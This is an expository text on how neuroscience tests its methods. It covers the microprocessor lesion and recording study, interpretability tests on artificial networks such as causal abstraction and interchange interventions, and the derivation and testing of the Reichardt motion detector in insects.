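With few animals, the significance test is too easy to pass. Three monkeys make only three pairs, and a standard two-sided rank test that compares three values with three others cannot reach the usual 5 per cent threshold, however bad the model is. Whether the model passes overall then depends entirely on the second condition. The choice of measure matters too, since a model may resemble the animals on one measure and not on another. Feather and colleagues accept that each measure creates a different test.

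Using another animal as the benchmark can also change when researchers consider a model good enough. Suppose recordings from one mouse predict another's responses with a score of 0.60 after correction for noise, and a model scores 0.54. The model falls nearly half short of the noise ceiling of 1, but it reaches 90 per cent of the other mouse's score. Feather and colleagues report figures of around 90 per cent for mouse visual cortex and for a common test of object recognition in monkeys, and recommend that researchers move on to harder tests. In a part of the monkey's frontal cortex, the best models still score far below another monkey.

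## The microprocessor experiment and what it shows

Neuroscientists have no design plans against which to check their account of a circuit, so they often cannot tell whether a method has given them the right answer. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem. Researchers don't know whether their methods will be useful because they lack the data, and they don't know whether the data will be useful because they cannot test the methods. One way out is to test the methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

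### A radio for biologists to repair

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined such a test. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and felt that the more facts his field collected, the less it understood. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he picked a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. He asked how biologists would repair it if they knew only that it was a box that should play music.

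The biologists in his story buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that the music depends on a long metal rod and names it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds that the music also depends on a graphite part, and shows that the radio can play without the rod. The two sides argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which part the radio needs, presumably because the parts are aerials for different wavebands. Each side's result was correct for the switch position it had tested.

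Eventually the biologists have a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal, and they can repair a radio in which one part has visibly burnt out. But a radio may also fail because several of its tunable parts are slightly out of tune, which the biologists could not tell from the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could repair it because engineers have a standard, quantitative notation for circuits, and he blames biology's difficulties on its lack of one. His own radio stayed broken, partly because he no longer had its diagram.

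*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story about brain research. One neuroscientist tapes electrodes to a computer's circuit board, and another photographs the heat it gives off. A third lowers a fine electrode into the processor, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and announces the discovery of a number area. A fourth collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and learns that the display needs the video card. Both stories are persuasive, but each author decided in advance what the researchers would find.

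### The chip and its three behaviours

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did the experiment on a real processor, the MOS 6502. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wires to map 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) and all the connections between them. Another 1,018 transistors, which only hold wires at a high voltage by default, did not show up in the images, so the group inferred them from the rest of the circuit.

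A simulator based on this map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treating the three games as three behaviours of one animal. The chip only started the games up. Nobody could play them because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick.

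Computer science students learn how such a processor works. It repeats a short cycle:

1. It fetches the next instruction from memory.
2. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off.
3. Those parts carry out the instruction. For example, the arithmetic unit may add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each.
4. The chip keeps the result in a register or writes it to memory, and the cycle starts again.

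Engineers can explain each of these parts. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, made of smaller adders for single binary digits. To add 1 and 1, a one-digit adder writes 0 and carries 1, much as the cash register does with decimal digits. Each small adder is made of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both its inputs are 1, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead anyone towards this description.

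### Wiring and lesions

The two researchers had previously written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types according to their connections and positions, and had applied it to the region of the chip containing three of the registers. It found several groups of transistors. One group holds information in time with the chip's clock, and another controls when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Two others mostly contain inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.

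These groups make sense to someone who knows the design. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so a researcher who interpreted the groups as different cell types would be wrong. The groups also don't show how the registers take part in an instruction.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. With 1,565 of the transistors, all three games still started, and with 1,560 none did. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

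The three games differ only in the programs on their cartridges, and nothing in the chip is specific to any of them. An experimenter could still easily call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three to use a certain instruction while starting up, a transistor that helps decode that instruction would look specific to Donkey Kong, even though hundreds of other games might need that transistor too.

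The transistors that had no effect are just as easy to misread. Some may do work that isn't needed to start a game. Forcing a transistor on is also different from removing it. If a game needs a transistor to be on the whole time, forcing it on changes nothing, but removing it would stop the game.

### Recordings from every transistor

Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. Physiologists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing depends on some feature of what the animal sees. A few of the chip's transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. But the researchers knew from the chip's design that the five examples they presented had no direct role in setting that brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip's work and the picture on the screen both change from one stage of a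 game to the next.

They then looked for coordination among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly for the whole group. Very small correlations can have this effect when there are many of them. If every pair among 64 equally variable transistors had a correlation of only 0.05, the variance in the number active at once would be 1 + 63 × 0.05 ≈ 4.2 times what it would be if they were independent. Neuroscientists have also found weak correlations between pairs and strong overall coordination in the brain, and often assume that this pattern will reveal how neurons interact. Since the chip shows the same pattern with very simple interactions, the pattern alone reveals little about how the parts interact.

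Electrodes in the brain often pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so the researchers also averaged the switching in several regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and their strength fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings, even though the chip has only one kind of component. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation, but many neuroscientists would treat them as clues to what a region computes or how regions communicate.

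The study also used these regional signals to test Granger causality, a common method for working out which brain areas influence which. One signal "Granger-causes" another if the pasts of both signals together predict the second better than its own past alone. Researchers could tell which results were right only because they knew the chip's design. The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

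The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording reduced their activity during Space Invaders to six underlying signals, so that each transistor's activity was approximately a weighted sum of the six. They compared the six with 25 signals they knew the chip uses. One closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that determines whether the chip reads from or writes to memory.

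This was probably the most successful analysis, because the signals it found are real and important. But the researchers recognised them by comparing them with a list of known signals, which nobody has for a brain. They also set the number of components to six by hand, because six gave the most interpretable results. And discovering that a processor has a clock doesn't explain what the processor does at each tick.

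### The argument and its premises

Jonas and Kording infer that neuroscience's current methods may not produce an understanding of the brain, however much data researchers collect. Their reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. We know what it is to understand the chip.
2. The analyses are representative of how neuroscientists study brains.
3. The analyses did not lead to an understanding of the chip, although the data were complete and free of noise.
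4. Brains are no easier to understand with these methods than the chip is.
5. So more data alone will probably not lead to an understanding of the brain.

Critics have disputed every premise, and the two researchers concede some of the objections themselves.

### Which understanding was missing?

The chip was already understood by several of the usual endpoints before the experiment began. The wiring map was complete, and the simulator predicted all the activity, including the effects of interventions, so it passed even the strictest test of a predictive model. Jonas and Kording say that their results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding, by which they mean an account that runs from the instruction cycle down to the transistors. This is close to the endpoint "algorithm verified in the parts".

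The choice is reasonable, since electrical engineers want such an account, but others are possible. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, start from Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a system can fix it. They define reverse-engineering a circuit as being able to write a short program that takes a desired behaviour and finds the smallest set of changes that would produce it.

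For example, they should be able to raise the vending machine's price from 1.50 to 2.00 by changing the packet-release threshold from 150 to 200. Replacing the whole machine would also work but would not be a minimal change. The program has to be short so that nobody can pass by storing a complete simulation and trying everything.

Gurushankar and Grover prove that, under their assumptions, no single procedure can do this for every possible system. People may still succeed with particular systems, and the two researchers do so with some toy examples, including one based on the brain's reward network. The lesion study falls short under their definition because its results would help someone stop Pitfall from starting, but not make it do anything else.

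### A chip that only starts games

The objection to treating the analyses as representative is that neuroscientists also form hypotheses and design tasks to test them, rather than only running standard analyses on whatever an animal happens to be doing. Starting a video game involves many of the chip's operations at once, so it is a poor way to find out what any one of them does.

A better task would isolate one operation. Suppose the chip did nothing but add pairs of small numbers, and an experimenter broke the connection that passes the carry from the lowest binary digit to the next. The sum 1 + 2 is 01 + 10 in binary, which needs no carry, so the chip would still output 3. But 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, and without the carry the chip would output 0. The experimenter could use such errors to work out what the connection does.

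Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But they argue that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult, and may be impossible, to find behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain. This is a good argument for most behaviour, but barn owls locating a sound, for example, face a fairly narrow problem. Jeffress's hypothesis also gave physiologists something specific to look for, whereas nobody analysing the chip began with a comparable idea. Jonas and Kording concede this, and say they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contains them.

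They also left out stimulation. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests changing the voltage on one transistor and measuring the output, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. Together with the wiring map, the results might provide the account that engineers want. He takes the idea from experiments on larval zebrafish, in which researchers recorded from nearly the whole brain and then stimulated small groups of cells. But he does not know how to get past single neurons in a brain, because nobody knows what the next larger modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

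These objections considerably narrow what the result shows. Jonas and Kording say they tested the "naïve use" of the methods. Their experiment is good evidence against what they set out to criticise, collecting enormous datasets in the hope that standard analyses will explain them. It is much weaker evidence against experiments that test a particular hypothesis.

### The engineers who read the wiring

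People did reverse-engineer the 6502 from its wiring, which seems to contradict the claim that the methods failed. Brown says an engineer who has traced a radio's components and drawn its circuit diagram has understood how it works. *The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 preprint, draws the opposite lesson from the 6502, that a complete wiring diagram reveals which parts can influence each other but not what the system computes.

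The two views are easier to reconcile if we ask what else the reader of the diagram knows. Visual6502's map was enough to build a simulator because engineers already know how transistors behave. They can also recognise a logic gate or an adder in the map because they have seen others. Gardner (2022), in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, says a small set of principles governs electronic circuits, so engineers can predict what a circuit does from its parts and connections. Neuroscientists have no such principles for most neural circuits, and don't yet know which properties of neurons matter for computation and which only keep the cells alive.

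So the wiring map contained enough information for an engineer, but the clustering algorithm did not extract it. Jonas and Kording call the map a crucial first step and say their paper would have been impossible without it. They complain that neuroscience lacks methods for inferring function from wiring. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches.

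### Are brains any easier?

A processor does far less in parallel than a brain, and a transistor has several orders of magnitude fewer inputs than a typical neuron. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason to be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it behaves identically every time. They think it is closer in scale and specialisation to the worm *C. elegans* than to a mouse.

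Lazebnik had already argued that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one. This is true only if the approach suits both systems equally well. Doctors learn a great deal about hearts with a stethoscope, for example, even though it reveals nothing about a microprocessor.

Some of the methods may suit brains better than microprocessors, because lesions and tuning curves are most useful when different parts do different jobs. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every game, and the games differ in what is stored on their cartridges. In a brain, much of the difference between one skill and another is in the synapses, so an experimenter has a better chance of finding cells that matter for one skill and not the other. Jonas and Kording admit that a large mammalian brain is far more specialised than the chip, but they argue that its functions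 are only approximately localised and that even its primary visual cortex contains a great variety of cells.

Neurons must save energy and cannot fire at a negative rate, and *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) points out that the same two constraints make artificial networks easier to interpret. This is another reason to think the brain may be easier to interpret than people often assume. Nobody yet knows whether such advantages outweigh the difficulties of the brain's size and noise, so the claim that brains are no easier is plausible but unproven.

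### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Artificial neural networks avoid some of these objections. They resemble brains more than a processor does, and experimenters can record from and alter every unit. Lindsay (2022) proposes using them to test neuroscience's methods systematically in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Lindsay and Bau (2023) repeat the proposal in *Testing methods of neural systems understanding*.

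After training, nobody knows which algorithm a network uses, so the researchers have no answer to compare their results with. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because people who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it. The choice of six signals for the chip was open to this danger. She would judge a method by what happens when researchers act on its results, with four grades:

- The results are empty or uninterpretable.
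- They suggest an interpretation, but no experiment to test it.
- They suggest an experiment, but it does not confirm the interpretation.
- They suggest an experiment, and it does.

For example, a network might learn to recognise handwritten digits in noisy images. If an analysis separates the activity that represents the digit from the activity that represents the noise, deleting the noise activity should help the network recognise digits better. If it does, the method earns the highest grade for that network.

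Studies of artificial networks suggest that a unit's tuning is a poor guide to its importance. DeepMind (2018) reported that units that strongly preferred particular images were no more important to a network than other units. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a similar result from Lindsay's group. Some units in an image-recognition network responded only to certain objects but had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things. A physiologist who found such cells in a brain would probably think they were essential.

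Representational similarity analysis has problems too. Researchers use it to compare two systems by checking whether the same pairs of stimuli produce similar activity in each. Lindsay cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another. The study found that the results of the analysis depended partly on features of the networks unrelated to their function, and that certain features of how the activity changed over time indicated the computation more consistently.

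Lesions can be much more informative than they were on the chip. The Transmitter reports that Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to identify 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some units impaired only face recognition, and disabling others impaired only object recognition, while damage to an early layer impaired both equally. The researchers could infer that the network had developed separate parts for the two tasks in its later layers. The two skills did depend on different units, unlike the three video games on the chip, but the lesions still don't show how the network recognises a face.

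These studies used different networks and asked different questions, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. They do support the claim that a lack of data is not the only obstacle. Researchers have complete access to large language models and study them with tools very like those of neuroscience, but according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), their explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons.

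*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats finding information in a system and showing that the system uses it as separate steps. The analysis that found the chip's clock signal did not show that the chip uses it. To find out what a register does, an experimenter could overwrite the number in it just before an addition and check the sum, as with the vending machine's stored number. The simulator would have allowed this test, but the experimenter would need a hypothesis about what the register holds.

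## Testing an algorithm by intervening on the parts

The endpoint "algorithm verified in the parts" requires an experimenter to match each of the algorithm's intermediate quantities to particular parts of the system, overwrite each quantity there, as with the chip's register, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This joins two of Marr's levels, because the same experiment tests which steps the circuit performs and which cells carry them out.

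In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for a system to run one algorithm rather than another. Researchers have mostly studied this question in artificial networks, which they can record from and alter freely.

### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and always gets the right total. It might first compute a + b and then add c, or first compute b + c and then add a. Both methods give the same total, such as 6 for (1, 2, 3), so the totals can't show which one the network uses.

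The experimenter picks some units that might hold the intermediate sum. Then she makes a swap:

1. She runs the network on (4, 5, 7) and records the activity of those units.
2. She runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the units' activity with what she recorded.
3. She lets the rest of the network finish and reads the output.

If the units hold a + b, they now carry 4 + 5 = 9, and the network adds the 3 from the current input to get 12. If they hold b + c, they carry 5 + 7 = 12, and the network adds the 1 from the current input to get 13. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use these units, and an output of 16 would suggest that they already hold the complete total.

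She has to choose the inputs carefully. If she had recorded from (4, 5, 6) instead, the first hypothesis would predict 9 + 3 = 12 and the second would predict 1 + 11 = 12, so she could not use the swap to tell them apart.

An interchange intervention sets part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input. The units therefore take only values that occur in normal operation, whereas silencing them may put them in a state they never otherwise enter.

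### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a system if interventions on the system's parts have the effects that the algorithm says they should. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the detailed system, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the system. The map τ translates states of the system into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. The equation holds if changing the network, running it and translating the outcome (the left side) gives the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with it (the right side). In the addition example, both sides equal 12 if the network computes a + b first.

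In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of items and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. The algorithm computes whether the first two items match, does the same for the second two, and compares the results.

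Two units together encode the first of these decisions. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first two items. Items of 5 and 3 give activities of 2 and 0, while items of 5 and 5 give 0 and 0. The variable "the first two match" is therefore true exactly when the two units are equally active.

Trained networks tend to spread each quantity over many units that also carry other quantities. Suppose one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q. Then p is half the sum of the two units, though neither holds it alone. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of units matched the algorithm in a network trained on the pairs task, but that the algorithm did match once researchers rotated the space of the units' activity, which amounts to taking weighted sums like this one. They therefore say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm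 is an abstraction of the system after some such recoding. Which recodings to allow is a separate decision.

### Scoring many swaps

A single swap could come out right by luck, so researchers make thousands. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the system's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

The score needs a baseline. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing gives 0.5. In the addition example, suppose the units really hold a + b and the experimenter draws all the numbers at random from 0 to 9. The b + c hypothesis still predicts the right output whenever a and c change by the same amount between the two inputs. This happens in 670 of every 10,000 cases, so the wrong hypothesis scores 0.067.

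A score a little below 1 is harder to interpret. Adding enough exceptions to the algorithm could always make it fit perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, since it lets us describe the exceptions as the system's mistakes.

### How a wrong algorithm can pass

Researchers usually let a computer search for the recoding that gives the highest score. The main objection to the test is that a flexible enough search will find a high-scoring recoding for almost any algorithm.

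The addition network shows how this can happen. Suppose that after its first step it has three units, holding a + b, b and c, and that it adds the first and third to get the total. The network computes a + b first. But an experimenter who believes it computes b + c first could recode the three units as b + c, a and b, since a is the first unit minus the second. For the input (1, 2, 3), these are 5, 1 and 2. She replaces the 5 with 12, the value from (4, 5, 7), and translates back into the original units. Because b is still 2, c has to become 10, while a + b stays at 3. The network adds 3 and 10 and outputs 13, which matches her prediction of 1 + 12.

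Her hypothesis would pass for every pair of inputs. But she has only put the network into the state it would reach with (1, 2, 10), and those numbers add up to 13 in any order.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a false fit of this kind nearly always exists. If any recoding is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, provided four conditions hold. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, every layer must have states that lead to each possible output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The second condition matters in the addition example because the experimenter could not have recovered b + c if the network had kept only a + b and c.

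The theorem guarantees that a recoding exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also searched for some. They used language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. With flexible recodings, it scored 100 per cent even on models that could not do the task at all because their connection strengths were still random.

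In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one the networks used. The task was to work out "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each represent whether two items are equal. A second algorithm, "Q and (P or R)", gives the same answer. When the researchers allowed only rotations, networks trained on the first algorithm matched it almost perfectly in the second layer, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75. With flexible recodings, both algorithms scored nearly 1.

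### Several algorithms in one small network

Rival algorithms can pass an intervention test even when the experimenter doesn't mix units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler steps in many ways. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is.

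Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on this network and found that both fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 perfect mappings onto its units. They also removed parts of the network to see which smaller circuits still computed XOR, then looked for consistent ways to interpret the units of those circuits. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. When they repeated the search for mappings with many other networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping.

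XOR is an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs. Apart from noise, an experimenter can make just 16 ordered pairs from them, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per network when they trained networks on several logical functions at once, although the improvement levelled off after four functions. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of perfect mappings rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. We can't tell from these results how many algorithms would pass in a brain, which is far larger than these networks but also does far more.

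Some hypotheses that appear to be rivals may be compatible, as with modular addition. Researchers thought two circuits for it used different algorithms until *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* identified the one they share. Both circuits place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" circuit adds the two angles, so 1 and 3 give 4. The "pizza" circuit takes the point midway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, as does the midpoint of 0 and 4, which have the same sum. A researcher could verify the shared algorithm without knowing which circuit a network uses. The two hypotheses about a + b and b + c, however, are real rivals because they disagree at the same level of detail.

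Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict and control a system could accept any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This position is reasonable for an engineer, but taking it means giving up on finding out which algorithm the circuit runs.

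### Restricting the mappings and changing the inputs

One reply to the objection is to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations. This rule would have ruled out the false fit in the addition network, because no rotation of its three units makes the b + c hypothesis pass for every pair of inputs. The rule also has some justification, because a unit typically adds up weighted inputs and so can easily read a quantity that earlier units store as a weighted sum.

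The rule that a recoding must be a rotation is still an assumption about how the system stores information. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored each symbol's position in the size of an activity pattern, which a rotation can't separate out. A researcher who followed the rule could wrongly reject the algorithm such a network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how complex a recoding may be.

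Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs that were not used to find it. In the main language experiment, the sentences for fitting and testing were different but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely new names for the test, they could no longer find a flexible recoding that worked on the random model, but the algorithm still scored 100 per cent on the trained model. The test with new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the original test had not done.

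Geiger and colleagues rely mostly on this second reply. They accept that, with unlimited recodings, a network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense, but say that an algorithm explains little unless it helps to predict behaviour in new cases. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she uses the general algorithm for pairs, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down. If she can't, she has learned something narrower.

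Testing on new inputs doesn't catch every error. The false b + c fit works for any numbers, so only the limit on recodings would rule it out. The evidence for an algorithm is therefore stronger if it passes both checks, and stronger still if the experimenter has also run them on its closest alternatives.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that fitting an algorithm to a network doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. They propose a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether one network's internal activity resembles the other's as closely as it resembles that of its own variants. They tried this on six hand-built solutions to one task, deciding whether a list contains each number from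 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sorted the list and two counted its entries. The method distinguished all six, and the sorting solutions scored as more similar to one another (0.43 on average) than to the counting ones (0.01). The method could be useful for comparing animals, but a match would not reveal the shared steps.

### The test in an animal

Nothing in the theory restricts it to artificial networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists weather patterns and human brains among the things that researchers have analysed with it. The interventions are the difficult part. To make a proper swap in an animal, an experimenter would have to:

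- identify the cells that hold an intermediate quantity and record their activity for one input;
- reproduce that activity while the animal processes another input, silencing some cells and activating others at the right moments;
- leave neighbouring cells undisturbed;
- measure behaviour, or activity further along the circuit, finely enough to tell the rival predictions apart;
- repeat this for many pairs of inputs, including new ones.

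Because of degeneracy, she may also have to find the mapping again in each animal.

The closest experiments impose chosen activity patterns on identified cells. In 2019, groups led by Karl Deisseroth and Rafael Yuste separately recorded which neurons in a mouse's visual cortex responded to stripes at a certain angle, then used focused light to activate a small number of them. The mice had learned to respond to those stripes, and when the neurons were activated, they often behaved as if they had seen the stripes. But the light mainly stood in for the stimulus, which is like changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 3) in the addition example. Both hypotheses predict 9, so the result can't show which steps happen in between.

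An older experiment came closer to changing an intermediate quantity. In 1990, William Newsome's group asked monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, and passed a weak current through clusters of neurons that responded most strongly to one direction. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards that direction, as one would expect if later stages use these cells' activity to determine the motion. However, the current added to the cells' activity instead of replacing it, and nobody knew exactly which neurons it activated. Experiments that move the heading signal in a fly's brain are closer to a true swap, because the experimenters choose the new heading and can check whether the circuit then represents it.

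## Fly motion vision dated by each endpoint

Motion vision in insects is a good case for comparing the endpoints because specialists agree on most of the findings and their dates. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt published an algorithm for it, based on the behaviour of a beetle. Other researchers then spent more than half a century looking for the cells that carry out the algorithm, mostly in flies.

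Animals use motion to steer, catch prey and avoid predators. A single photoreceptor (a light-sensitive cell in the eye) cannot detect the direction of motion, because it responds the same way whether a bar passes from left to right or from right to left. The nervous system has to compare signals from at least two neighbouring points over time.

### The beetle and the detector

Hassenstein and Reichardt tethered a beetle so that it walked on the spot, turning a globe of Y-shaped junctions under its feet. They measured how strongly moving patterns made it turn left or right. According to Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, the detector they proposed accounted for the results quantitatively. In its simplest form, its output is

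R(t) = A(t − τ)B(t) − A(t)B(t − τ).

Here A and B are the brightness at two neighbouring points, with A on the left, and τ is a short delay. Each product combines the delayed signal from one point with the current signal from the other.

Suppose the delay is 50 milliseconds, and a spot of light moving right passes A at time 0 and B 50 milliseconds later. Each point produces a brief signal of 1:

| Time | A(t) | B(t) | A(t − τ) | B(t − τ) | R |
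|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 ms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A spot moving left passes B first. If it reaches A 50 milliseconds later, A's current signal coincides with B's delayed signal in the second product, so R is −1. If the spot moves right but takes 200 milliseconds to get from A to B, A's delayed signal has ended by the time B responds, so R stays at 0.

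The detector has to multiply the signals, or do something similar. If it only added A's delayed signal to B's current one, the total over time would be the same for both directions of motion.

### Why the best speed depends on the stripes

The detector also leads to a less obvious prediction. Suppose the animal sees stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave of amplitude a and wavelength λ, the width of one bright and one dark stripe together. If the stripes move at speed v, each fixed point in the animal's view brightens and darkens f = v/λ times a second, which is the temporal frequency.

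A more realistic detector replaces the pure delay with a first-order low-pass filter, whose output follows its input gradually with a time constant τ. The filter divides the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency f by √(1 + ω²τ²), where ω = 2πf, and delays the wave by an angle θ, where tan θ = ωτ.

Point B receives the same wave as A, but later by an angle φ = 2πd/λ, where d is the angle between the two points as the eye sees them. The average product of two sine waves is half the product of their amplitudes, times the cosine of the angle between them. That angle is φ − θ for the detector's first product and φ + θ for its second. The terms that contain the mean brightness cancel in the subtraction, so the average output is

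⟨R⟩ = (a²/2) × [cos(φ − θ) − cos(φ + θ)] / √(1 + ω²τ²).

The bracket equals 2 sin φ sin θ, and sin θ is ωτ/√(1 + ω²τ²). This gives

⟨R⟩ = a² × sin(2πd/λ) × ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²).

For a given pattern, only the last factor changes with speed, and it is largest when ωτ = 1. The best temporal frequency is therefore 1/(2πτ), which for a time constant of 50 milliseconds is 1/(2π × 0.05) ≈ 3.2 Hz. (With a pure delay of 50 milliseconds, the last factor would be sin ωτ, and the first peak would be at 5 Hz.)

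The width of the stripes changes the height of the peak but not its frequency. The best speed is the wavelength times this frequency, so it is about 64 degrees per second for a wavelength of 20 degrees and 127 for a wavelength of 40. A device that measured speed would have the same best speed at both wavelengths. *Contrast-Independent Biologically Inspired Motion Detection* derives the same result for a detector with an additional filter, which changes the best frequency but leaves it independent of wavelength.

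The formula also implies that very fine stripes can appear to move backwards. If λ is between d and 2d, sin(2πd/λ) is negative, so the output has the wrong sign. Neighbouring facets of a fruit fly's eye point about 5 degrees apart, so this should happen for wavelengths between 5 and 10 degrees.

### Testing the predictions

*Miniature brain encodes optomotor response behavior in tiny thrips*, published in 2026, tests the prediction about speed in very small insects by measuring how strongly thrips turned to follow stripes moving at different speeds. They turned most strongly at about 150 degrees per second when the stripes had a wavelength of 45 degrees, and at 419 degrees per second when the wavelength was 120 degrees. For all four wavelengths tested, the response peaked at a temporal frequency of about 3.5 Hz.

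Recordings from flies agree with the formula above, but only once the cells' response to a moving pattern has settled. According to *Neuronal representation of visual motion and orientation in the fly medulla*, large motion-sensitive cells in blowflies respond best at 2 to 5 Hz at that stage, but at 10 to 20 Hz just after the pattern starts to move.

In *Properties of Individual Movement Detectors as Derived from Behavioural Experiments*, Reichardt and Egelhaaf (1988) tested the prediction that a single detector's output would fluctuate as the stripes pass and might briefly signal the wrong direction. This is expected because the mean brightness affects the output from moment to moment, even though it cancels out of the average.

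Researchers held houseflies in place, showed them moving stripes with a wavelength of 40 degrees through vertical slits, and measured the force with which the flies tried to turn. When the slits were 8 degrees wide, the detectors behind each slit received nearly the same signal at the same time. Although the pattern moved steadily, the turning force rose and fell as the stripes passed, and at times it was in the wrong direction. With slits 40 degrees wide, the fluctuations almost disappeared, because the flies were combining signals from detectors at every position along the wave.

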